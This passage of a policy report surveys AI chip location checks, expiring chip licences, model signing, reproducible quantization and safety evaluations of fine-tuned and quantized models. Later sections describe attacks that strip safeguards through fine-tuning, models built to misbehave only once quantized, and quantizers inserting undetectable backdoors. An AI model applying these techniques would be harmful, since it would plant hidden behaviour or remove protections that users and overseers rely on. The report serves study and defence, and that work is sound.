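IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen landmarks would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), also from IAPS, gives a much higher estimate of up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The landmark range is consistent with 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each, figures that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS. Even the top of that range is only about the price of 460 H200s.

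Landmarks can query only chips that have power and a network connection. They could not have located the H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November, or detected the loss of a box in transit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore also suggest random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back.

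If the data-centre company has sold 40 of its 1,000 chips and BIS asks for ten, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of the ten has been sold. If BIS asked for a new ten every month, the chance of requesting at least one sold chip within a year would be more than 99%. The disruption would be modest, since data centres already replace broken GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of them a year. However, the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a relabelled chip.

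### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a free service, Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring its GPUs after sale. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent reads the GPUs' temperature, power use, errors and settings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent cannot change anything on the machine, and Nvidia publishes its source code so customers can check what it collects.

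Once a day, or on demand, the agent also runs the usual attestation on each GPU, but only for the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, are monitored but not attested. Hopper chips can sign reports, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't verify them, so it offers no signed evidence about the H200s that BIS has licensed for China.

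The service relies heavily on customers to report where their servers are. Its dashboard groups servers by "compute zone", meaning a physical or cloud site. According to Nvidia's manual for the agent, *Usage*, the customer can name the zone when enrolling a server and can later overwrite or delete that name. Such a name is a declaration by the customer, much like the address on an end-user statement. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could also estimate which country a chip was in from the delay to Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia's announcement of the May release does not describe such a measurement.

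Accounts differ on how much location data Nvidia can see. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company could tell if its chips appeared in a forbidden region. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in November 2026 that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. BIS would apparently see the data when a customer presented it in an audit.

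The owner can also stop reporting. The manual gives one command that removes a server from the service and another that makes the agent write its data to a local file instead of sending it. Both have legitimate uses, such as retiring a machine, but the data-centre company could run the agent on the 960 chips it kept and remove it from the 40 it sold.

### The November 2026 requirements

In November 2026, Nvidia gave cloud companies stronger reasons to stay enrolled in Fleet Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware, which cited Bloomberg, cloud companies in Southeast Asia now have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence of all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national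 security, export control compliance programs* reported that customers would use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that Nvidia would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

NVIDIA was under pressure over diverted chips. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg had found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Blackwell chips can attest, but a daily firmware check would give the same result in Shanghai as in Malaysia. The check could have exposed the move only if it came with evidence of location, or if somebody had noticed that the servers had stopped reporting.

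Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that ignores it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also has not given a starting date or explained how it will determine location in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The obvious penalty is to stop selling to the company, which would matter to a neocloud that wanted next year's chips but not to a front company that had already bought what it needed.

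Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It has not said how many GPUs the new requirement applies to, so outsiders cannot work out what share the 100,000 represents, as TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* noted.

TradingCenter also gives an example of a change that no location check would catch. A cloud company rents a server to an approved customer and later, without moving the server, gives somebody else access to it.

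### Licences that expire

Everything so far relies on the owner to answer questions. An expiring licence would instead stop the chip from working properly unless the owner kept renewing it. *Resourced Authority* (2026) defines "offline licensing" as a signed authorisation, with a budget and an expiry, that the chip checks for itself without contacting a network. A design by James Petrie, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes, shows how it could work:

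1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. Each authorised computation lowers the counter. When it reaches zero, the chip stops working properly.

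The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. Because the chip counts its own work, it needs no trustworthy clock, and it can run for months without a network connection. In a variant from the RAND Corporation, a GPU whose licence has run out slows to 1% of its normal speed, so forty diverted chips would together do less work than one licensed chip.

If the licence lasted three months and the company sold the forty chips the day after renewing it, the new owner would have almost three months of full use. A dishonest seller could then extend this by forwarding the chips' random numbers to the authority and sending the licences back. To prevent this, the authority would have to check each chip's location before renewing its licence, so licensing and location checks work better together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests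 that an authority could stop licensing a batch that went missing.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of small licence checkers on each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. Ten thousand checkers of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks this estimate is too optimistic, because protecting each checker against power analysis and deliberate electrical faults would take up more space.

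### Counting operations and recognising workloads

An authority could also use the same counter to measure how much computation a chip had done. H100s already count their operations and the data they move. According to Ansari, adapting those counters would be the cheapest option and the least secure, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Counts from Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor would be harder to falsify.

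A meter measures how much computation chips do, which is a poor guide to what the computation is for. Suppose each of the 1,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at full speed, they would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the point at which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A run of that size would be easy to detect with a meter. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, so the company could alter a finished model of that size in little more than a day, and the meter readings would look much like those from any other day.

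Cloud companies could supply more detail from records they already keep, such as chip-hours, network traffic and power use. Ansari cites classifiers that used this kind of data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, in tests covering ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

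Splitting a job is another way to evade these checks. Ansari reports a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have been divided into 58 runs of 10²² operations each. If those runs were spread across several cloud companies, none would stand out unless the companies compared records.

Researchers have proposed a more exact report in which the chip's firmware regularly saves a hash of the weights during training. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a sample of chips, have part of the training repeated, and compare the results with the hashes. This would tie a record of the work to a particular model. But nobody has shown a way to do this that is both efficient and provably secure, and repeating the work requires a computer that both sides trust.

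### Limits on links, and taps on the network

A different approach is to make the chips unsuitable for large training runs. One proposal that Ansari reviews would let chips exchange data at full speed only within a small approved group. Outside the group, they would be limited to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 900 an H100 can reach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* presents this as a way to sell chips to countries that would not otherwise get them, since the restriction would apply wherever the chips went.

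However, developers are learning to train models over slow links. A model with 10 billion weights takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so sending a copy at 1 gigabyte per second takes 40 seconds. INTELLECT-1 was trained on computers in several parts of the world that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so a 40-second transfer would take less than 2% of the time. It is unclear whether this method would work for frontier models, which are far larger, but a limit set in 2026 could be much weaker by the time chips built to comply with it are widely used.

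Inspectors could also collect evidence without relying on the chips, by using network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. In one arrangement, a passive splitter would divert some of the light from the cables leading into the building that houses the 1,000 chips, and a simple device would hash the copied data. The authority would receive only the hashes. The company would keep the data, or be able to reproduce it, and declare what the chips had been doing.

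Later, the authority would pick some hashes at random. The company would have to load the matching data into an isolated computer on its own premises, where both sides could check the equipment. That computer would repeat the declared work, for example by running the declared model on the recorded inputs, and report only whether the results agreed. The company could not swap in harmless-looking data, because it would not match the hash. The authority could also recheck old records with better software.

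Storing the tapped traffic would be a burden, because a link carrying 100 gigabits per second at full capacity moves about 1.1 million gigabytes a day. Somebody also has to guard or monitor the cables so that the company cannot bypass the tap. A tap on one building gives no information about a second building that the company has not declared.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's feasibility study, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms of this kind on a four-step scale adapted from technology readiness levels. Ansari drew the mechanisms from policy proposals and engineering papers, mostly from 2022 to 2026, and merged overlapping ideas. "Deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Needs research" (2 and 3) means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative"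 (1) means it is only a concept. Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly documented version. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

| Mechanism | Rating | Rating of a more demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable | |
| Recognising AI workloads | Deployable, if the operator cooperates | Near-term, against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | |
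| Power monitoring | Deployable, as a rough guide | Near-term, to identify AI work |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term, in software | Needs research, in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Tracking chips through the supply chain | Deployable, from trade data | Near-term, with a chip registry |
| Attesting workloads in a trusted execution environment | Needs research | |
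| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Needs research | |
| Remote attestation with renewable licences | Near-term, on existing security features | Needs research, against states |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | |
| Refusal of service by cloud companies | Deployable | |
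| Limits on links between chips | Near-term, outside the chip | Speculative, in the chip |
| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research | |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Needs research | Speculative, as politics |
| Export controls | Deployable | |
| Licensing of large training runs | Deployable, as a reporting duty | Needs research, if hardware enforces it |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Deployable, for existing restrictions | Near-term, as a full system |

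Ansari did not build or test anything, so the ratings depend on the quality of the reviewed papers, some of which are becoming outdated. For example, the rating for workload attestation draws on reports that confidential mode cannot yet span several GPUs, but Blackwell GPUs already encrypt the links between them in that mode.

More mature methods are also not always more useful. Avellar and Grunewald rated their own list of methods for maturity, effectiveness and intrusiveness. They call checks on export documents relatively established but not very effective, because people forge documents. They rate delay-based location checks as novel, highly effective and not invasive. They judge a method by whether it makes evasion harder, even if evasion remains possible, and by that standard the software version of these location checks looks worth having now.

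Most mechanisms that could limit or prove how a chip is used, rather than where it is, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. Counting from April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, the United States and its allies may no longer dominate advanced chip manufacturing, and so may have lost the power to insist on such features.

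### Back doors and remote shutdown

Nvidia has long opposed giving anybody remote control over its chips. In August 2025, it said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, and a back door is a hidden way to access it. According to Transformer, Chinese authorities had been asking about the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently prompted by the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law on location checks.

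Transformer replies that delay-based location checks need neither a kill switch nor a back door. The chip uses a key that Nvidia already installs to sign a number, then sends it back. IAPS adds that the method would only let owners prove roughly where their chips were, and that nobody could use it to monitor the chips without the owners' cooperation. These are good answers as far as location goes. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software four months later, it repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors, and the software is consistent with that claim.

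The answers don't work for expiring licences, because a chip that stops when an authority withholds a signature has a kill switch, even if everybody knows about it. If a hospital runs its model on licensed chips and the authority's office is offline on renewal day, or in dispute with the hospital's government, the hospital loses the use of its computers although it has done nothing wrong. Anybody who stole the signing key could also license any smuggled chip.

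Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Ansari also expects many countries to reject any system that leaves chip-producing states in control. Petrie and colleagues partly agree, saying that fully automatic checks on the device are probably unrealistic because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

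Fleet Intelligence has no shutdown feature, so it can help detect a diverted chip but cannot disable it. Detection gives a neocloud that fears losing its supply of chips reason to stay honest, but a buyer in Shanghai who already has the chips can ignore the finding.

In 2025, Transformer also reported a commercial argument against tracking. Foreign customers might turn to Huawei if they thought American chips were spying on them, and the controls would then weaken the advantage they were meant to protect. Huawei was still far behind in quality and volume at the time. The industry's main lobby groups also called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. That request is less persuasive now that Nvidia requires neoclouds to use its own tool for location audits.

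### Privacy

A delay check shows roughly where a chip is and nothing about the data on it. The uncertainty of hundreds of kilometres protects the owner's privacy but limits the check's use for the H200s that BIS has licensed for China. Those chips are supposed to be in the country, so the authority needs to know whether they are with the approved buyer or in a building across town. A difference of 10 km changes the round trip by only a tenth of a millisecond. IAPS reports that recent methods have a typical error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed, but landmarks in China would be within reach of the people being checked.

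Monitoring how chips are used is much more intrusive than checking their location. Usage records can reveal a company's strategy, and a government could use them against its critics. Network taps that release only hashes would protect customers better, though customers would have to trust the isolated computer that rechecks their data not to leak it. Some loss of privacy or certainty seems unavoidable, because an authority that learns nothing about a job cannot tell whether it is translation or weapons design.

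### Silent chips and chips already sold

A smuggler will not install Fleet Intelligence or respond to a landmark, so the authority can only treat missing reports as a warning. To do that, it needs a registry of which chips should be reporting, and from where. At the replacement rate in the supercomputer study, the company with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year to faults, so if forty stopped reporting in the same month, that would need an explanation. Avellar and Grunewald propose following up with a video inspection or a visit.

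Even a perfect registry would cover only declared chips. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later drew on a much wider range of information about each country. For chips, that might include power use, trade records and reports from former employees.

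Manufacturers could add delay checks to many chips already in use through a firmware update, but the owner has to install it. Features that need new circuits have to wait for new chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will run for years with few guarantees or none. An authority could make updates a condition of repairs, spare parts or further sales. That would give it some influence over the data-centre company, which will need to replace failed GPUs, but very little over whoever bought the forty.

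## What does a signature on model weights cover, and what do later changes undo?

A chip can answer a challenge about its own state, but the language model that the developer published on 1 March cannot, because weights are only numbers in a file. The data-centre company can copy the file, train the model further or shrink it to fit cheaper machines without the developer knowing. The developer can sign the release, publish a record of how it made the model, and try to train the model so that other people find it hard to alter.

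### How model signing works

In the example the model is a single file, but most releases are a folder. It holds the weights, split into several large pieces, along with settings, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads) and a chat template (which arranges a conversation in the layout the model learned in training). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, signs such folders:

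1. The developer's software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It puts the hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the list and publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model.
4. Whoever downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature.

The check fails if anyone has changed a listed file. The signature covers only the list, which is a few kilobytes even for a 140-gigabyte model, so nearly all the work is hashing. *Sentry* (2025) is an attempt to make the hashing faster.

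The developer can sign with an ordinary key, with a key that its company certifies, or through Sigstore, a public service for signing software. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a publisher who uses Sigstore logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs, and leaves an entry in a public log, so the publisher doesn't have to guard a secret key for years. The person checking the signature has to specify whose it should be, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* do, because an impostor can sign a doctored model under their own account and produce a valid signature.

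*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only the weights, so people can later change templates and settings without breaking the signature. This gap would close if publishers signed the whole folder and operators checked it every time the model ran. Checking is currently weaker than signing. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, but operators still have to verify the signatures by hand when they load those models onto servers, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). An operator who checks only on download could miss later changes to the files on its own disks.

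A valid signature identifies the publisher and the exact bytes signed, but it is not evidence that the model is safe. A developer can sign a model with a flaw that it has not found or that it put there, and the signature still verifies after somebody finds the flaw. The signature also does not show the hospital which model the data-centre company is running. The hospital can hash its own copy of the file, but it needs other methods to check a model on somebody else's computer.

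### Lists of components and records of history

A signature by itself carries almost no history. Software companies record history in a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats, and CycloneDX has a machine learning version that covers models and datasets. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that such a list shows what is in a file but not which download site passed it on. A reader also can't tell from the list alone whether its author left something out.

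Signing the list would at least make any changes to it detectable. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) works towards signed records of this kind. Maruseac and colleagues said in 2025 that their group was working with the coalition to add training data sources, hardware and compliance details to the signing format. At the time, the format only reserved space for them.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a whole chain of signed records as a draft internet standard. Each record contains a hash of the one before it:

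| Record | What the signer puts in it |
|---|---|
| Training data | One hash that stands for every document |
| Weights | A hash of the weights, the model's name and version, and an identifier for the training run |
| Quantization, if any | Hashes of the original, the smaller copy and the program, and how far rounding moved the weights in each layer |
| Deployment | Which weights a server has loaded, a report from its hardware, and the key it will sign with |
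| Output | A signature on each answer the model gives |

An auditor could start from a single answer and work back to the training data. The draft prescribes a Merkle tree for the documents' hashes. The developer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. To prove that one document was among 15 million, the developer would need to reveal only 24 other hashes, because 24 rounds of pairing can cover 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, documents.

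The chain protects the records from later alteration, but the signers still decide what goes into them. In Sharif's sample record for training data, for example, the developer fills in a field declaring that it has licences for everything. The draft of March 2026 also has no separate record for fine-tuning or merging, so a company that trained the model further could start a new chain with its own data and weights and leave out the original model. Sharif revised the draft in August, but it is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted.

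### What people change after release

Most later changes are ordinary adaptation. The hospital may want a model that writes discharge letters in the hospital's style, and the data-centre company may want one that runs on fewer chips.

| Change | What happens | Do the signed files stay intact? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training changes the weights | No, unless the result is an adapter |
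| Merging | Somebody combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them | No |
| Adapter | A small extra file of trained numbers adjusts the model's calculations | Yes |
| Quantization | Software rounds the weights and writes a new, smaller file | The original does, but the new file has a different hash |
| New chat template | The model receives conversations in another layout, or with added instructions | Only if the signature leaves the template out |
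| New tools | The operator connects the model to a search engine, database or other program | Yes |

A failed hash check at least gives the hospital a reason to ask questions. Adapters and tools are a harder problem, because the hospital could confirm that all 140 billion bytes are unchanged and still be using a model that behaves differently. Adapters are also small. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of fine-tuning typically trains a set of numbers less than 1% the size of the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is under 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes each.

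Once the weights change, the original signature no longer verifies the new file. Comparing the model with possible parents may still reveal its descent, but only as an inference. Quantization can in principle be checked more directly, because it is a fixed calculation that anyone with the original weights could repeat and compare with the new file.

### Rebuilding a quantized model

People who run models on their own machines mostly use quantized copies, usually made by someone other than the developer. To quantize a model to four bits, the software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and divides each weight by its block's scale, storing the nearest whole number. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.13 comes to 2.6, so the software stores 3 and the model uses 0.15 when it runs. This shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to about 40 gigabytes.

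Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular quantized files an outsider could rebuild bit for bit. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of files in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file in each, Liu and Tsai looked for four things:

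- the full-precision weights
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one (statistics, gathered by running the model on sample text, that tell the software which weights to round most carefully)
- the version of the quantization program
- the environment in which the program ran, such as the compiler and the type of processor

None of the 198 repositories had all four. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the environment, so no publisher could have recorded all four in the file's own metadata. Liu and Tsai therefore also read the publishers' written descriptions. They found the program's release number in 19 and the compiler, target processor or arithmetic setting in none. The full-precision weights and any calibration file were available much more often. They were available for 148 repositories (75%) if weights from the parent model's repository count, and for 111 (56%) if the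 repository itself must supply the weights.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository supplied one file at roughly four bits per weight and one at eight. Using only the publisher's description page, which omitted two settings, they reproduced one of the eight files.

One was the recipe, which sets how heavily each part of the model is rounded. The label "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mix of precisions, but for three of the four models, this publisher had used another mix under the same label. The finished file contains the details of that mix, but choosing the named preset would not reproduce it. For one model, Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 of the quantized versions on offer. They matched all 23 by following the recipe, but none by using the named presets.

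The other setting concerns arithmetic. To work out a × b + c, some builds of the program round once, at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60:

one rounding: 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088

two roundings: 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01

A difference like this can lead the program to pick a slightly different scale for a block and therefore store different numbers. For example, a weight of 0.1251 is 2.502 steps of 0.0500, which rounds to 3, but 2.497 steps of 0.0501, which rounds to 2.

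With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most servers, and five matched on Arm processors. Two of the Arm failures came from a single component, where the processors store blocks of zeros in different but equivalent ways. The file that failed on both types of processor came from an older release of the program, which adapts itself to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six set-ups without finding the one the publisher used.

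A patient outsider can therefore rebuild some of the files by guessing the settings. Liu and Tsai count at least three such files among the 198 sampled, and the true number may be much higher because they tried to rebuild only a few.

The calibration file is harder to recover. Liu and Tsai reran the calibration on the text that the publisher had linked, and none of the 186 entries exactly matched those in the publisher's file. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, but quantizing the model with their version changed 141 of its 335 components. A publisher who wants others to check the quantization has to supply the calibration file itself.

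The arithmetic problem, by contrast, is easy to fix. When Liu and Tsai compiled llama.cpp so that it always rounded twice, x86 and Arm processors produced identical files in all four formats they compared. The loss of quality was negligible, and in one test perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's maintainers had not made this the default.

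### What a matching rebuild leaves out

The person who quantizes a model could sign the smaller file. That signature would show who made the file, but not that it came from the developer's weights, so a dishonest quantizer could add a back door and sign the result. The developer's signature doesn't link the two files either, because it covers only the original. To check that the smaller file came from the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the quantization and compare the results.

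Liu and Tsai suggest that quantizers sign a list of everything they used: the hash of the original, the recipe, the calibration file, the environment and the template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and post their results in a public log, so the hospital could look up the result instead of repeating the calculation. Sharif's quantization record would supply some of this information, but it doesn't require the calibration file or a description of the environment, and someone with another kind of processor couldn't work out how to build an equivalent program from a hash of the original one.

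A random sample of blocks would be quicker to check but, like the laboratory's sample of chips, is a poor way to catch a few alterations. If somebody has altered m of a file's N blocks and the rebuilder checks k of them, the chance of missing every altered block is at most

e^(−km/N)

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks, the rebuilder would have to check about 810,000. If only one block were altered, the same chance would require checking 95% of the file, and checking all of it would take little more work.

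Even an exact match between a rebuilt quantized model and the published one proves only that the quantizer did the rounding honestly. Researchers have shown that a developer can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized, and an honest rebuilder would reproduce the bad copy exactly. A quantizer could also choose calibration data to steer the rounding, and the signed list would show which data was used but not why the quantizer chose it.

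A mismatch is also ambiguous when honest builds differ. Liu and Tsai measured the ordinary variation between copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model and estimated that someone could make up to about two million small changes, just under 0.2% of the four-bit weights, that would be indistinguishable from it. In another test, they made changes too small for any of their statistics to detect, and these altered the model's next word on two of three prompts. This is a reason not to rely on the rounding-error limits in Sharif's draft, because a targeted change can stay within them.

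### Safety evaluations after fine-tuning

Suppose the developer tested its model in February and found that it refused 95% of a set of harmful requests. The data-centre company then trains the model on a few thousand harmless examples. Would it still refuse 95% of the harmful requests?

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Each run used 14,624 ordinary questions and answers from one of two public collections, with anything related to safety removed. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave each saved version 440 unsafe requests, and an automatic judge counted how many it fulfilled.

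Every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more requests than its original. The results also varied by chance. After four passes, one version of Llama fulfilled 73%, and another with the same training data and settings but a different random seed fulfilled 82%. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions produced a much smaller increase, which suggests that the damage comes mostly from unfamiliar content and not from training itself.

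A year later, the same group got a more mixed result when Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets, such as school maths problems and yes/no questions about a text, had answers that software could check, so the researchers could track the model's progress at its task, as a real user would. They put 1,840 unsafe requests to each version. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two passes through the data and then less common. After the fifth pass, two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and a Qwen model with 4 billion was safer. Only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, was worse on average, which agrees with the earlier study.

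Part of the disagreement may come from the different judging methods. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content. When they applied both methods to the same models, the results diverged. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard wrongly marked many of these replies as unsafe.

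These experiments show that a developer's February score is weak evidence about a version that somebody fine-tuned in May, and that testing the new version once, with one judge, may not be enough to tell whether it is dangerous. They don't show that harmless fine-tuning always makes a model dangerous.

### Safety evaluations after quantization

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether quantization affects safety by comparing three small chat models with their own 4-bit copies, after registering the main tests in advance. To measure the noise, Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which are almost identical to the originals. The 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the originals on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates did not significantly change. One changed answer is therefore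 weak evidence that a copy has become less safe.

| Model | Test | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Continues with harmful content after Kaya supplies the start of a compliant reply | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Complies with prompts written to get round its refusals | 45.0% | 34.8% |

The copy of Qwen became less safe in its test. When Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand, the estimated increase was larger but very uncertain, at 19 percentage points (between 6 and 33). The copy of Llama complied less often, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled the dangerous ones, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

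Kaya also found that the effect depended on the exact rounding errors, not just their overall size. Shuffling the errors, or replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size, produced shifts that averaged close to zero. The choice of program mattered too, as 4-bit copies made with llama.cpp's Q4_K_M preset behaved much like the originals for both models. Kaya concludes that people have to compare each copy with its original, and that neither the number of bits nor a general quality score predicts the result.

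Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested more kinds of behaviour, with 300 prompts for each. When they rounded Qwen3-4B's weights to four bits, the model followed instructions almost as well as before (82% against 83%). But it complied with requests to deceive 54% of the time, up from 43%, and with unsafe requests 19% of the time, up from 15%. With 300 prompts, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of three or four points, so the increase in deception is probably real, while the increase in unsafe answers could easily be chance.

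Their results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, look far worse but may overstate the loss of safety. Its score for fulfilling unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78% at four bits, but 42% of its answers had become repetitive nonsense, up from 3%. As with Llama Guard and the single letters, the judge may have counted some of the nonsense as unsafe.

For the hospital, this means a safety report should give the hash of the exact file the evaluators tested, along with any adapter and template. If the data-centre company runs a 4-bit copy, the hospital needs results for that specific copy, because even two copies with the same name and number of bits may behave differently.

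### Training safeguards to last

A developer could try to build a model whose safeguards survive later changes, instead of asking everyone to test again after each one. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and many reported that their models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked such models, the best model lasted only several hundred steps.

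*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put the claims through a common test on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had special defences. It modified them in nine ways, some harmless in purpose and some not. For each pairing of model and modification, it ran 40 trials to find the settings that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one of the nine modifications.

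The defences made little difference. One model, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower than its undefended counterpart, but even before any tampering it scored only 0.18 on the general test, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks without a serious loss of ability. Harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness as well. The increase looks worse than the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, but Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings, while an ordinary user would look for the most useful ones.

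Some defences worked against a weak attacker, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted the settings of a defence called Booster, one Qwen model's harmfulness score following such an attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, every version they tried still scored 0.82 or more. Defences of this kind might therefore protect somebody who fine-tunes carelessly, but not stop somebody who wants to remove the safeguards.

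Before releasing a model, a developer can also fine-tune it as an attacker would and test the result. This gives some idea of what later versions could do, which a test of the untouched model cannot. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists realistic tests of this kind among the field's unsolved problems.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

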